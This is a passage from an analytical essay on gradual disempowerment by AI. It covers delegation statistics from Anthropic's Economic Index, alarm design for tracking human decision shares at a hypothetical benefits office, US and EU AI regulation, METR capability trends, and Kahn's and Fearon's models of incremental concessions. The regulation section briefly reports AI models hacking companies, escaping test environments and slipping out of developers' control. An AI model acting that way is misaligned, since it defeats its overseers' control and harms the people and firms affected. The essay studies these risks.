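The sponsors' interests could also affect the numbers. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The direction of any bias isn't obvious, since AI companies might want job losses to look small while a retraining charity needs them to look serious.

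Even a perfect count of white-collar jobs would only be a proxy for human control. An office can cut staff while people still make every important decision, or keep its staff and have them approve whatever the software proposes. The count is most useful for estimating how many people will be able to do the work in the future. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment" in human skills, which resembles Collingridge's hedging circle. A fall in entry-level jobs is roughly what we would expect to see early in that process, although a weak job market would produce much the same fall.

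### Delegated and collaborative use

The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer to the handover itself. Since early 2025 Anthropic has used AI to classify samples of Claude conversations by how people work with the model. In "automation" the user hands over a task, either with almost no back-and-forth (a "directive" conversation) or with corrections along the way. In "augmentation" the user works through the task with Claude, learns something from it or asks it to check their work. The figures for Claude.ai, the consumer chat service, run as follows:

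| Sample | Collaborative (augmentation) | Delegated (automation) | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – | – |

Delegation overtook collaboration for the first time in August but had lost its lead three months later. Someone who saw only the August figure could easily have thought that people were rapidly handing over their work. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* for January that the underlying trend was still toward delegation, but that the August spike had overstated its speed. They suggested that new product features, such as persistent memory, might have encouraged more collaborative use. The figure for February 2026, from the trade news site PPC Land, shows collaboration up by another point.

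Even the modest long-run rise in delegation is uncertain. For the September 2025 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) switched to a newer Claude model to classify conversations. As a check, they ran the older model on the same August conversations, and it put delegation at 45% instead of 49%. That four-point gap is as large as the whole rise from January to November. They still found a significant increase in directive use with the older classifier, so the trend is probably real, but the series is too sensitive to the choice of classifier to be used for setting an alarm.

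The figure for chat can also stay steady while use shifts elsewhere. Businesses and developers reach Claude through an API (programming interface), where 77% of business use was automated in August 2025. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that coding tasks were moving from the chat service to the API. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% in chat and risen by 14% in the API. The same report found a sharp fall in API automation, but this is less reassuring because the contents of the API sample had changed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become a large part of the traffic, and it splits one job into many small calls that the classifier labels as separate tasks.

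By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI. It now also rates Claude's autonomy, or how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so has a single human prompt. A government that had fixed its baseline on chat conversations in January 2025 would be measuring a shrinking share of AI use.

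Some of the Index evidence counts against the drift. In the March report, people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to work through a task with it and less likely to hand the task over. Long-term users are self-selected, though, and many were early technical adopters. In the June report, conversations on tasks from better-paid occupations had about one and a half times as many turns as conversations on tasks from the worst-paid occupations, so people seem to stay involved where the work is most valuable.

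Delegation also differs from loss of control. Someone who asks Claude to translate a letter has delegated the task without giving up anything that matters. Control depends on whether a person could have noticed a bad result and changed it, so the share of the output that people have time to read may be a better measure. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that interactive AI agents at their company were working six hours for every employee hour by August 2026. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week, so employees had started building tools to monitor the agents instead. Anthropic is a very unusual employer, but a benefits office could collect the same figure cheaply by comparing the hours it would take to read the system's decisions properly with the hours its staff have.

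### People who hand over their own judgement

For culture and personal life, the best study so far is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the Kulveit paper. The study calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for each of these, for example when the AI confirms a user's delusion, settles a moral question for them, or scripts a personal decision word for word.

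The researchers took 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the severe problems, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe problems were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a chatbot, about 76,000 a day would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

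Rates varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, against about 5% for healthcare and wellness and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In one cluster of conversations, users came back 50 to 100 times or more for ready-made romantic messages, with emojis and advice on when to send them. These users went back and forth with the AI constantly, which is the opposite of a directive conversation, so measuring delegation alone would be a poor way to assess them.

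Signs of actual harm were rarer. The researchers found evidence in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that a user had acted out of line with their values. In some of the latter cases, the evidence was that the user came back to say they regretted it. Most people who regret a message probably don't return to tell the chatbot, so these figures are likely underestimates.

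The ratings look usable for broad comparisons. Over 95% were within one severity level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" that should have been "severe" would pass. The filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems.

In a separate dataset of conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The cause is unknown, and the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed. These users also gave the affected conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If that holds generally, a company or ministry that relies on user satisfaction will see above-average ratings for the conversations it should worry about.

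Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their study has a large gap as a measure of the drift. Their definition concerns one person in one situation, while gradual disempowerment is structural and more permanent. A caseworker who understands what is happening and acts on their own values is not situationally disempowered, even if they no longer decide any claims. The measure could therefore fall to zero while the drift continued. It is probably better for measuring whether voters and officials still think for themselves.

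### The state

Government is the hardest of the three to measure. Statutes are public, so anyone can track their length, cross-references and sentence structure, but these don't reliably show how clear a law is. A better test would be to have legislators' staff explain, without AI, what a new law does in ten ordinary cases. Sharma and colleagues note that members of the UK House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. This is visible only because speeches are public, and AI use would be harder to detect in the briefing notes behind a vote, which usually aren't published.

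The Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg is the best-known source on democratic mechanisms. Each year it asks country experts to rate elections, courts and legislatures. The ratings work well for detecting a government that rigs a vote or ignores a judge. But they would probably stay high in a country that had free elections, independent courts and an active parliament but relied on the same AI system in all three to understand the law.

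No established index of human influence combines these pieces, and it may be too early for one, because a single number would need weights and nobody knows how to weigh lost caseworkers against unread statutes. For now, a government would do better with a few narrow measures, each tied to a decision that somebody cares about. For the benefits office, these could be the share of claims a person really decided, the time it takes a minister's instruction to change the outcomes of claims, and the share of appeals a person settled without the system's advice.

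### How income can rise while control falls

Governments already watch income and output closely, but these measures may not reveal a decline in human control, because both can rise while labour's share of the economy falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. AI then helps to triple output to 300, while labour's share drops to 25%. Workers now receive 75, so their income has risen by a quarter even though their share of the economy has fallen by more than half.

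Pay might even look most encouraging shortly before it collapses. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI takes over tasks until none are left for people. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If the real economy behaved this way, a warning based on falling wages would not come during the years when correction was easiest.

Redistribution can further hide the change. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every household generously, the income statistics would look excellent. But as Kulveit and colleagues point out, the state would gain economic leverage over people just when they had lost their leverage over it.

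Income does matter to control. People with money and free time can hire a lawyer, start a campaign or refuse a bad job, and shareholders have votes. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, the people who delegated the most were also the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and even autonomy at work. They may be right, or they may be the people least likely to notice a loss, and a survey of opinions can't show which. Heavy delegators also reported learning as much as everyone else, but Anthropic notes that people can lose skills while reporting that they learn more.

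### Why slow change escapes notice

Good data do little to reveal a slow decline if everyone compares them only with last year's. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome" in his field. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured later losses from there. As the stocks shrank, each new generation started from a lower level, so nobody's comparison showed the total loss.

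People's baseline can also shift well within a career. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore et al., 2019) used more than two billion Twitter posts to study when Americans commented on the weather. People remarked less on unusual temperatures after a few years of them, and their idea of normal seemed to be based on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. The tone of their posts suggested that they still disliked the extremes even though they mentioned them less.

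The weather findings may not apply to office routines, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent study on automation. Staff turnover could make a decline even harder to notice in an office, because a caseworker who joined last year has no memory of deciding claims unaided. Written records can make up for this, but only if somebody keeps the old definition of what was measured. The Economic Index was little more than a year old when its notion of a typical session had to be rethought.

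How officials present a trend also matters. Grace Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed some participants a town's winter temperatures over the years and others a record of whether its lake had frozen each winter. The underlying trend was equivalent, but people who saw the yes-or-no record judged climate change to have a greater effect. The researchers attribute this to an illusion of a sudden shift, created when a run of "frozen" is followed by a run of "not frozen".

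The benefits office could publish a similar record next to its percentages, such as whether people decided at least 85% of claims each quarter. This is honest as long as the office also publishes the underlying numbers and chose the 85% threshold before seeing the results. Otherwise, anyone could choose a threshold that puts the apparent break where it suits their argument.

### Setting an alarm

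At a hypothetical benefits office, people have decided 90% of the claims for some years. Their share then starts to fall by one percentage point every quarter. The auditor considers three alarms.

The most natural alarm sounds when the share of claims that people decide falls suddenly, say by five points or more within a year. The share falls only four points a year, so this alarm never sounds, even when people no longer decide any claims. Another alarm, which sounds when the share is ten points or more below a fixed baseline of 90%, goes off in quarter 10, when the share reaches 80%.

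The auditor could also use a cumulative sum, a method factories have used since the 1950s to detect machines slipping slowly out of adjustment. Each quarter, the auditor takes the shortfall from 90, subtracts an allowance of 1 for harmless variation, and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. The auditor raises an alarm when the total passes 8. In quarter 3, for example, the shortfall is 3, so the total rises by 2, from 1 to 3.

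| Quarter | Share decided by people | Fall over the past year | Points below baseline | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 87% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 86% | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 85% | 4 | 5 | **10 (alarm)** |
| 10 | 80% | 4 | **10 (alarm)** | 45 |

The cumulative sum triggers an alarm in quarter 5, more than a year before the fixed limit does, because it accounts for how long a shortfall lasts as well as how large it is. If the share fell to 87% and stayed there, the cumulative sum would trigger an alarm in quarter 6, but the fixed limit never would.

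All this depends on keeping the baseline fixed. If a manager resets it to the latest figure every January and restarts the running total from zero, the total climbs only to 6 each year, and the best of the three alarms never sounds. After ten years people decide half the claims, though every annual report has correctly stated that the change was within limits.

### False alarms and the choice of baseline

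A sensitive alarm will sometimes go off when nothing has changed. Someone has to look at a claim to tell whether a person really decided it, so in practice the auditor would check a sample. With 100 random claims a quarter, the estimate will typically be off by about three points, even if the true share stays at exactly 90%. On these assumptions, the cumulative sum would give a false alarm roughly once a decade, and the fixed limit about once a century. The alarm for a sudden fall would give one in about one quarter in seven, because it compares two uncertain estimates, and it would still miss the real decline in the example. Checking 400 claims a quarter would make false alarms from the cumulative sum extremely rare, which seems like little extra work for a large office.

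Whether one false alarm a decade is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only starts an inquiry, the auditor can use a sensitive setting. If it halted all further automation, managers would have good reason to demand a higher threshold, and they would probably get one after a couple of false alarms.

The office can also influence the number, which is a harder problem than random error. If managers know that the auditor counts human decisions, they can have caseworkers click "approve" on the system's proposals and report a steady 90%. To guard against this, the auditor could slip in test claims with wrong recommendations and count how many the caseworkers catch. If the catch rate fell while the reported share held steady, that would be a warning.

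The baseline is partly a political choice. The manager will prefer a recent year, because it makes the changes look small. The union will prefer the year with the most caseworkers. The supplier may argue, sometimes correctly, that the old figures are not comparable. A body with no stake in the result, such as the public auditor, should probably choose the baseline, and should do so before the next system arrives. If a definition has to change later, the auditor can apply the old and new versions to the same claims for a while and publish both results, as Anthropic's researchers did with their two classifiers.

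A legislature also need not treat the baseline as a target. The all-human office may have been slow, inconsistent or prejudiced, and the legislature might reasonably decide that people should settle only 60% of claims. It can then set a new baseline openly and keep the old one on the chart. The union and the claimants' groups can run their own alarms on the same published data. This would fit Lindblom's idea of many watchdogs, and a manager who wanted to move the baseline quietly would have to persuade all of them.

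## Taking the next step in time: piecemeal AI regulation so far

An alarm at the benefits office helps only if somebody can change the rules before the office reaches its next stage. Enough AI rules have now been passed, vetoed, copied and postponed that we can see how fast lawmakers act and how much they learn from each rule.

### State laws on frontier AI

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on "frontier" AI models, the most capable ones. It would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as a biological weapons attack. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, without considering whether people used them in high-risk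 settings or for critical decisions.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state (normally within 15 days), and not retaliate against whistleblowers. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 left out the shutdown and audit requirements. It also didn't address critical decisions, a gap Newsom had complained about.

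Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 took effect about two weeks after Hochul signed, so New York could not have learned from its results. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

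### Federal orders and bills

The White House moved faster, mostly through voluntary requests. An executive order of June 2026 asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The order targets the models that are best at hacking. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies can decline, and the government gains no authority to approve or block a release.

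On 29 September the White House followed this with a second order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord is not binding, but on 3 December officials and company leaders set the first deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also have January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

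Congress started with a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in early June. It would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

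In July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier requirements for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

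Three federal proposals were on the table in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Targeted News Service dates the SAFE AI discussion draft to 2 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, set out the differences:

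| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval, as with a licence | Government safety standards |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | The regulator may require them |
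| Republican sponsors | None | None | One |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

### What the steps learned from one another

In Lindblom's account, an official chooses the next step by looking at how similar past steps turned out. Almost no American policymakers working on AI have been able to do this, because earlier rules were too new or never took effect.

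Some steps copied earlier wording. In October 2026 Anthropic pitched members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's observation that the language mirrors California's AI laws, including SB 53. Copying saves time and spares companies from conflicting definitions, but it also put California's thresholds into a federal proposal before anyone knew whether they were right.

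Politicians also learned what their opponents would accept. The June draft would have frozen state laws, and the July FRONTIER Act still aimed at uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. By December, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". This partisan mutual adjustment took only six months, but legislators learned very little from it about which rules work.

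The strongest evidence behind the federal bills came from accidents, which gave legislators, like the beekeepers, a visible injury to point to. In July, House members responded to a hack by an OpenAI model with a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff cited developers losing control of AI agents and called for a law requiring independent monitors. The SAFE AI sponsors made a similar case in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), where Jacobs complained of models that escape test environments and hack other companies.

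Starting in January 2027, nearly three years after Wiener introduced SB 1047, California must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it receives and review whether its definition of a frontier model still fits.

### Europe's comprehensive law and Britain's sectors

The European Union tried something closer to Lindblom's root method. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act covers nearly all industries at once. It bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, requires transparency for some others, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models.

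The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. An office that uses such a system must assign trained people to oversee it and give them the authority to overrule or stop it. Nothing in the American sequence comes as close to addressing the problem at the benefits office.

These duties were supposed to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new date is December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. The Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards companies relied on were late. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), the governance scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser report that commentators also attributed the delay to pressure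 from the Trump administration. Either way, the EU changed its high-risk rules before they had applied to anyone, so it cannot have based the change on how they worked in practice.

In a 2023 white paper, the British government left AI regulation to existing regulators, who would apply five principles, such as fairness and accountability, in their own sectors under existing law. Gikay (2024), in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism*, defends this approach against the EU's. Gikay argues that the AI Act sorts uses of AI into fixed categories, so it regulates some too heavily and others too lightly, and cannot keep up as risks change. The paper proposes that British regulators apply one general principle for judging risk in context.

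Gikay attributes the compartments largely to the EU's wish to stay consistent with its product-safety laws. So even the comprehensive law built on existing policy, much as Lindblom would have expected. The Commission can add uses to the Act's high-risk list, but only within areas the Act already names.

The postponement partly supports Gikay, because a law that needs reopening before its main duties apply was probably too ambitious about timing. On human control, though, I would not count flexibility as a clear advantage for Britain. Gikay wants regulators to weigh how often a feared harm actually occurs, which is reasonable for biased hiring software. But a regulator who waited for harm from the drift to show would keep finding that the risk was low. Public benefits also have no specialist regulator, as banks and medicines do.

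Small legal steps can also loosen human control. British data protection law used to let organisations make important decisions about people entirely by software in only a few circumstances. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows this in most cases, provided that those affected can find out about the decision, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so disability claimants should have more protection than many others.

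Most AI rules so far are meant to keep dangerous models under their developers' control, while only a few affect whether people still run the institutions that use AI.

| Rule or proposal | Harm it mainly addresses | What it would change at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Disasters involving frontier models | Nothing directly; they bind developers |
| June 2026 executive order | Misuse of models that are good at hacking | Nothing directly |
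| September 2026 accord | Unsafe frontier models | Nothing directly |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR | Dangerous frontier models | Nothing directly |
| SAFE AI's human-oversight clause | AI development that runs without people | Nothing directly; it protects human control at AI companies |
| EU high-risk rules | Harm to safety and basic rights | Trained overseers who can overrule the system |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Unfair decisions by software | A claimant's right to have a person intervene |

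The SAFE AI clause is the American exception. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would keep people in charge of AI developers, which set the pace for other institutions.

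Even the EU rules, which give an overseer the power to overrule the system, don't limit how many claims one person must decide. An office could appoint one well-trained overseer for several hundred claims a day, and that person would have little time to disagree with the system on any of them.

### How fast small steps can go

In a 1979 article, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, Lindblom answered the complaint that small steps are slow. The speed of change is the size of the steps multiplied by how often they come, so a quick series of small changes can go further than a rare large one. A legislature that tightens a rule by one notch every quarter moves it 12 notches in three years, further than one that makes a single jump of eight in that time. Small steps can come more often because they provoke less opposition.

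The American record supports part of this. The 269-page draft met resistance within hours, while the White House went from its June order to the September accord in about four months, and to dated commitments in another two. But it moved this quickly by making requests that companies could refuse, though some company leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, have called for binding rules. In Lindblom's multiplication, taking steps more often achieves little if companies don't have to comply with them.

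The voluntary steps may have had more force than their wording suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing regime would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. But a later administration could drop a voluntary arrangement without asking Congress.

The steps also have to go in the same direction. The EU's amendment passed fairly quickly, but it delayed the oversight duty by 16 months.

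### Eighteen months at the present pace of AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how fast they improve. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

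If that rate holds, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the delay in months divided by 3.6:

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review under the June order | 0.3 | 1.2-fold |
| June order to September accord, about four months | 1.1 | 2-fold |
| Postponement of the EU's main high-risk duties, 16 months | 4.4 | 22-fold |
| Start-up period for most of the SAFE AI Act, 18 months | 5 | 32-fold |
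| A two-year legislative process | 6.7 | About 100-fold |
| Three years, as the EU took to adopt the AI Act | 10 | About 1,000-fold |

By this measure, the executive steps roughly kept up, while the legislative ones would fall far behind. Nobody knows whether the rate will hold for three years, so the bottom rows illustrate the problem and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

The doubling time looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10% in either direction would mean the horizons grow between 23-fold and 47-fold over 18 months.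 METR may also have timed more skilled people on its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time.

A 32-fold longer horizon also doesn't make a model generally 32 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Difficulty rises more steadily with task length outside that range, where the best models' horizons now are.

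A more serious objection is that AI does much worse on ordinary work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because real tasks are messier than test tasks and some may be impossible for anyone, but the gap is too large to ignore.

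A time horizon measures what a model can do, but the drift depends on AI's influence, which comes from what people hand over to it. Adoption is slower than model improvement because an office has to buy the system, connect it to old databases, satisfy its lawyers and persuade its staff. The benefits office spent two years on each stage, even though much better models probably came out every few months.

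At that speed, a legislature could act in time. Suppose it starts work when the office buys the advice system, takes two years to pass a law and allows 18 months before it comes into force. The law is then in force after three and a half years, six months before the system begins to decide claims. If the legislature instead waits for some evidence and starts when the system is drafting letters, the law comes into force a year and a half after the system begins to decide claims.

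Slow adoption could also end abruptly. AI models keep improving while an office delays buying them, and a supplier might eventually offer a single update that can both draft documents and make decisions. A change that regulators had expected to take four years would then happen in one month. Past adoption speeds are therefore an unreliable guide to how long a law can take.

### Correcting rules as knowledge grows

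Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that governments don't have to choose between regulating too early and regulating too late, because they can change a regulation once they understand the problem better. When steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser warn that regulators could make a similar mistake with AI, but they don't think waiting is safer, because waiting also shapes what happens, as when a government lets pollution run its course before cleaning up. They recommend humility about AI's long-term effects and want regulators to keep learning, including about how to learn better.

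This seems right to me as a reply to people who want to wait, and Lindblom would have agreed with most of it. It is less reassuring about the drift toward disempowerment. If a boiler regulator has been monitoring the wrong thing, the first explosion will reveal the mistake, but a loss of control over benefit decisions may never cause a failure that obvious.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede that agreement on a rule is often hard to reach and that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision, so rules usually outlast the evidence for them. With its amendment, the EU did revise a rule, but without any results from it and perhaps under foreign pressure. AI companies' political spending could push revisions in a similar way. For correction to work as the two scholars hope, the people revising a rule must have evidence about its effects, be independent enough to act on that evidence,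 and do so while the revision can still make a difference.

A legislature can shorten the delay by passing one law that lets a regulator make the small adjustments. The SAFE AI Act would let a regulator adjust limits on the growth of AI capabilities. It would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, though most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. An emergency power is little use against a slow handover, but a regulator with standing authority over benefit decisions could respond within months. If the auditor's alarm went off in one quarter, the regulator could require people to decide more of the claims in the next. But elected legislators would settle fewer of the details themselves, and they would depend on the regulator having staff who understand both the software and the work it replaced.

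## Adding up steps that each look harmless

A regulator with authority over benefit decisions could review every new step at the benefits office within months. It could still approve them all, because each might improve on the arrangement before it, without ever being asked to approve the combined change.

### Kahn's tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn named this problem in a 1966 article, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. Kahn taught in Ithaca, New York, which had lost its passenger trains. The railway had been the only dependable way in or out of town in all weathers, but on ordinary days people drove, flew or took the bus. Fares stopped covering costs, and the company withdrew the service, although none of the travellers had chosen to be without a train in a snowstorm.

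Kahn's test was to ask how much each resident would have pledged every year to keep the trains running. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 residents would each have pledged $20 a year and that the service lost $150,000 a year. Keeping it was worth $200,000 a year to them, more than it lost, so closing it was a mistake. But the railway sold only journeys, so residents had no way to pay for the assurance that a train would be there in winter.

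In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn argues that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market turns their choices into one large decision X, they would not necessarily have voted for X. If they would have voted against it, each of them has lost out by facing only the small choice. But they might also have voted for X. Finding out which requires somebody to work out what X is and put it to them.

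Caseworkers who can still decide a claim by hand are a bit like the winter train. Managers would all want them in the week the system fails, but have no budgetary incentive to keep them until then.

Ithaca's residents lost their trains but kept the power to bring them back, for instance by voting for a subsidy. Gradual disempowerment would be worse in this respect, because each step may also reduce people's power to refuse the next one.

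### Fearon's model of bargaining over power

The political scientist James Fearon modeled this kind of bargaining between states in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). In the model, two states divide a territory. Each year state 1 announces a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. War harms both sides, and the winner keeps the whole territory permanently. State 1's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held the year before, so any territory state 2 concedes this year leaves state 2 weaker next year. Both states know this, and state 1 cannot commit to stop asking for more.

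State 2 can fight now, at today's odds, or spend a year enjoying what it has left and then face the same choice at slightly worse odds. State 1 demands exactly the amount that makes these options equally attractive, and state 2 gives in. The result is a long series of small concessions and no war. Strategists call this salami tactics.

In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and each state values territory in proportion to its size. State 2 then concedes this fraction of the whole territory every year:

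c × (1 − δ)²

Here c is the loss state 2 would suffer from a war, measured in years of holding all the territory, and δ is the weight it gives next year relative to this year. If c is 1 and δ is 0.9, state 2 gives up 1% of the territory a year.

If territory had no effect on the odds of winning, state 2 would give up c × (1 − δ), or 10%, at once and nothing afterwards. When territory does affect those odds, state 2 resists much harder because its future power is at stake, and state 1 can take only 1% a year. But state 1 keeps making demands, so state 2 has lost the same 10% after ten years and goes on losing territory until it has none. More patience only slows the loss, to a hundredth of 1% a year when δ is 0.99.

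If each extra point of territory instead shifts the odds by less than a point, the concessions shrink over time and the division of territory stabilizes. With c at 1, δ at 0.9 and half a point of odds per point of territory, a state 2 that started with half the territory would keep about 30% of the total for good. If each point shifts the odds by more than a point, whichever side starts clearly ahead ends up with nearly everything.

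Peace in the model depends on three assumptions: state 1 can make its demands as small as it likes, the odds of winning a war change smoothly with territory, and neither state enjoys a gamble. If the smallest possible concession is fairly large, a patient state 2 may prefer to fight. It may also fight over a river crossing or a strategic height, because giving that up would suddenly worsen its odds and state 1 could not credibly promise to leave the advantage unused. State 2 therefore loses everything peacefully only when each concession is small. Similarly, a benefits office that proposed to automate all its decisions overnight would probably face a strike, but one that spread the change over four years of pilots might not.

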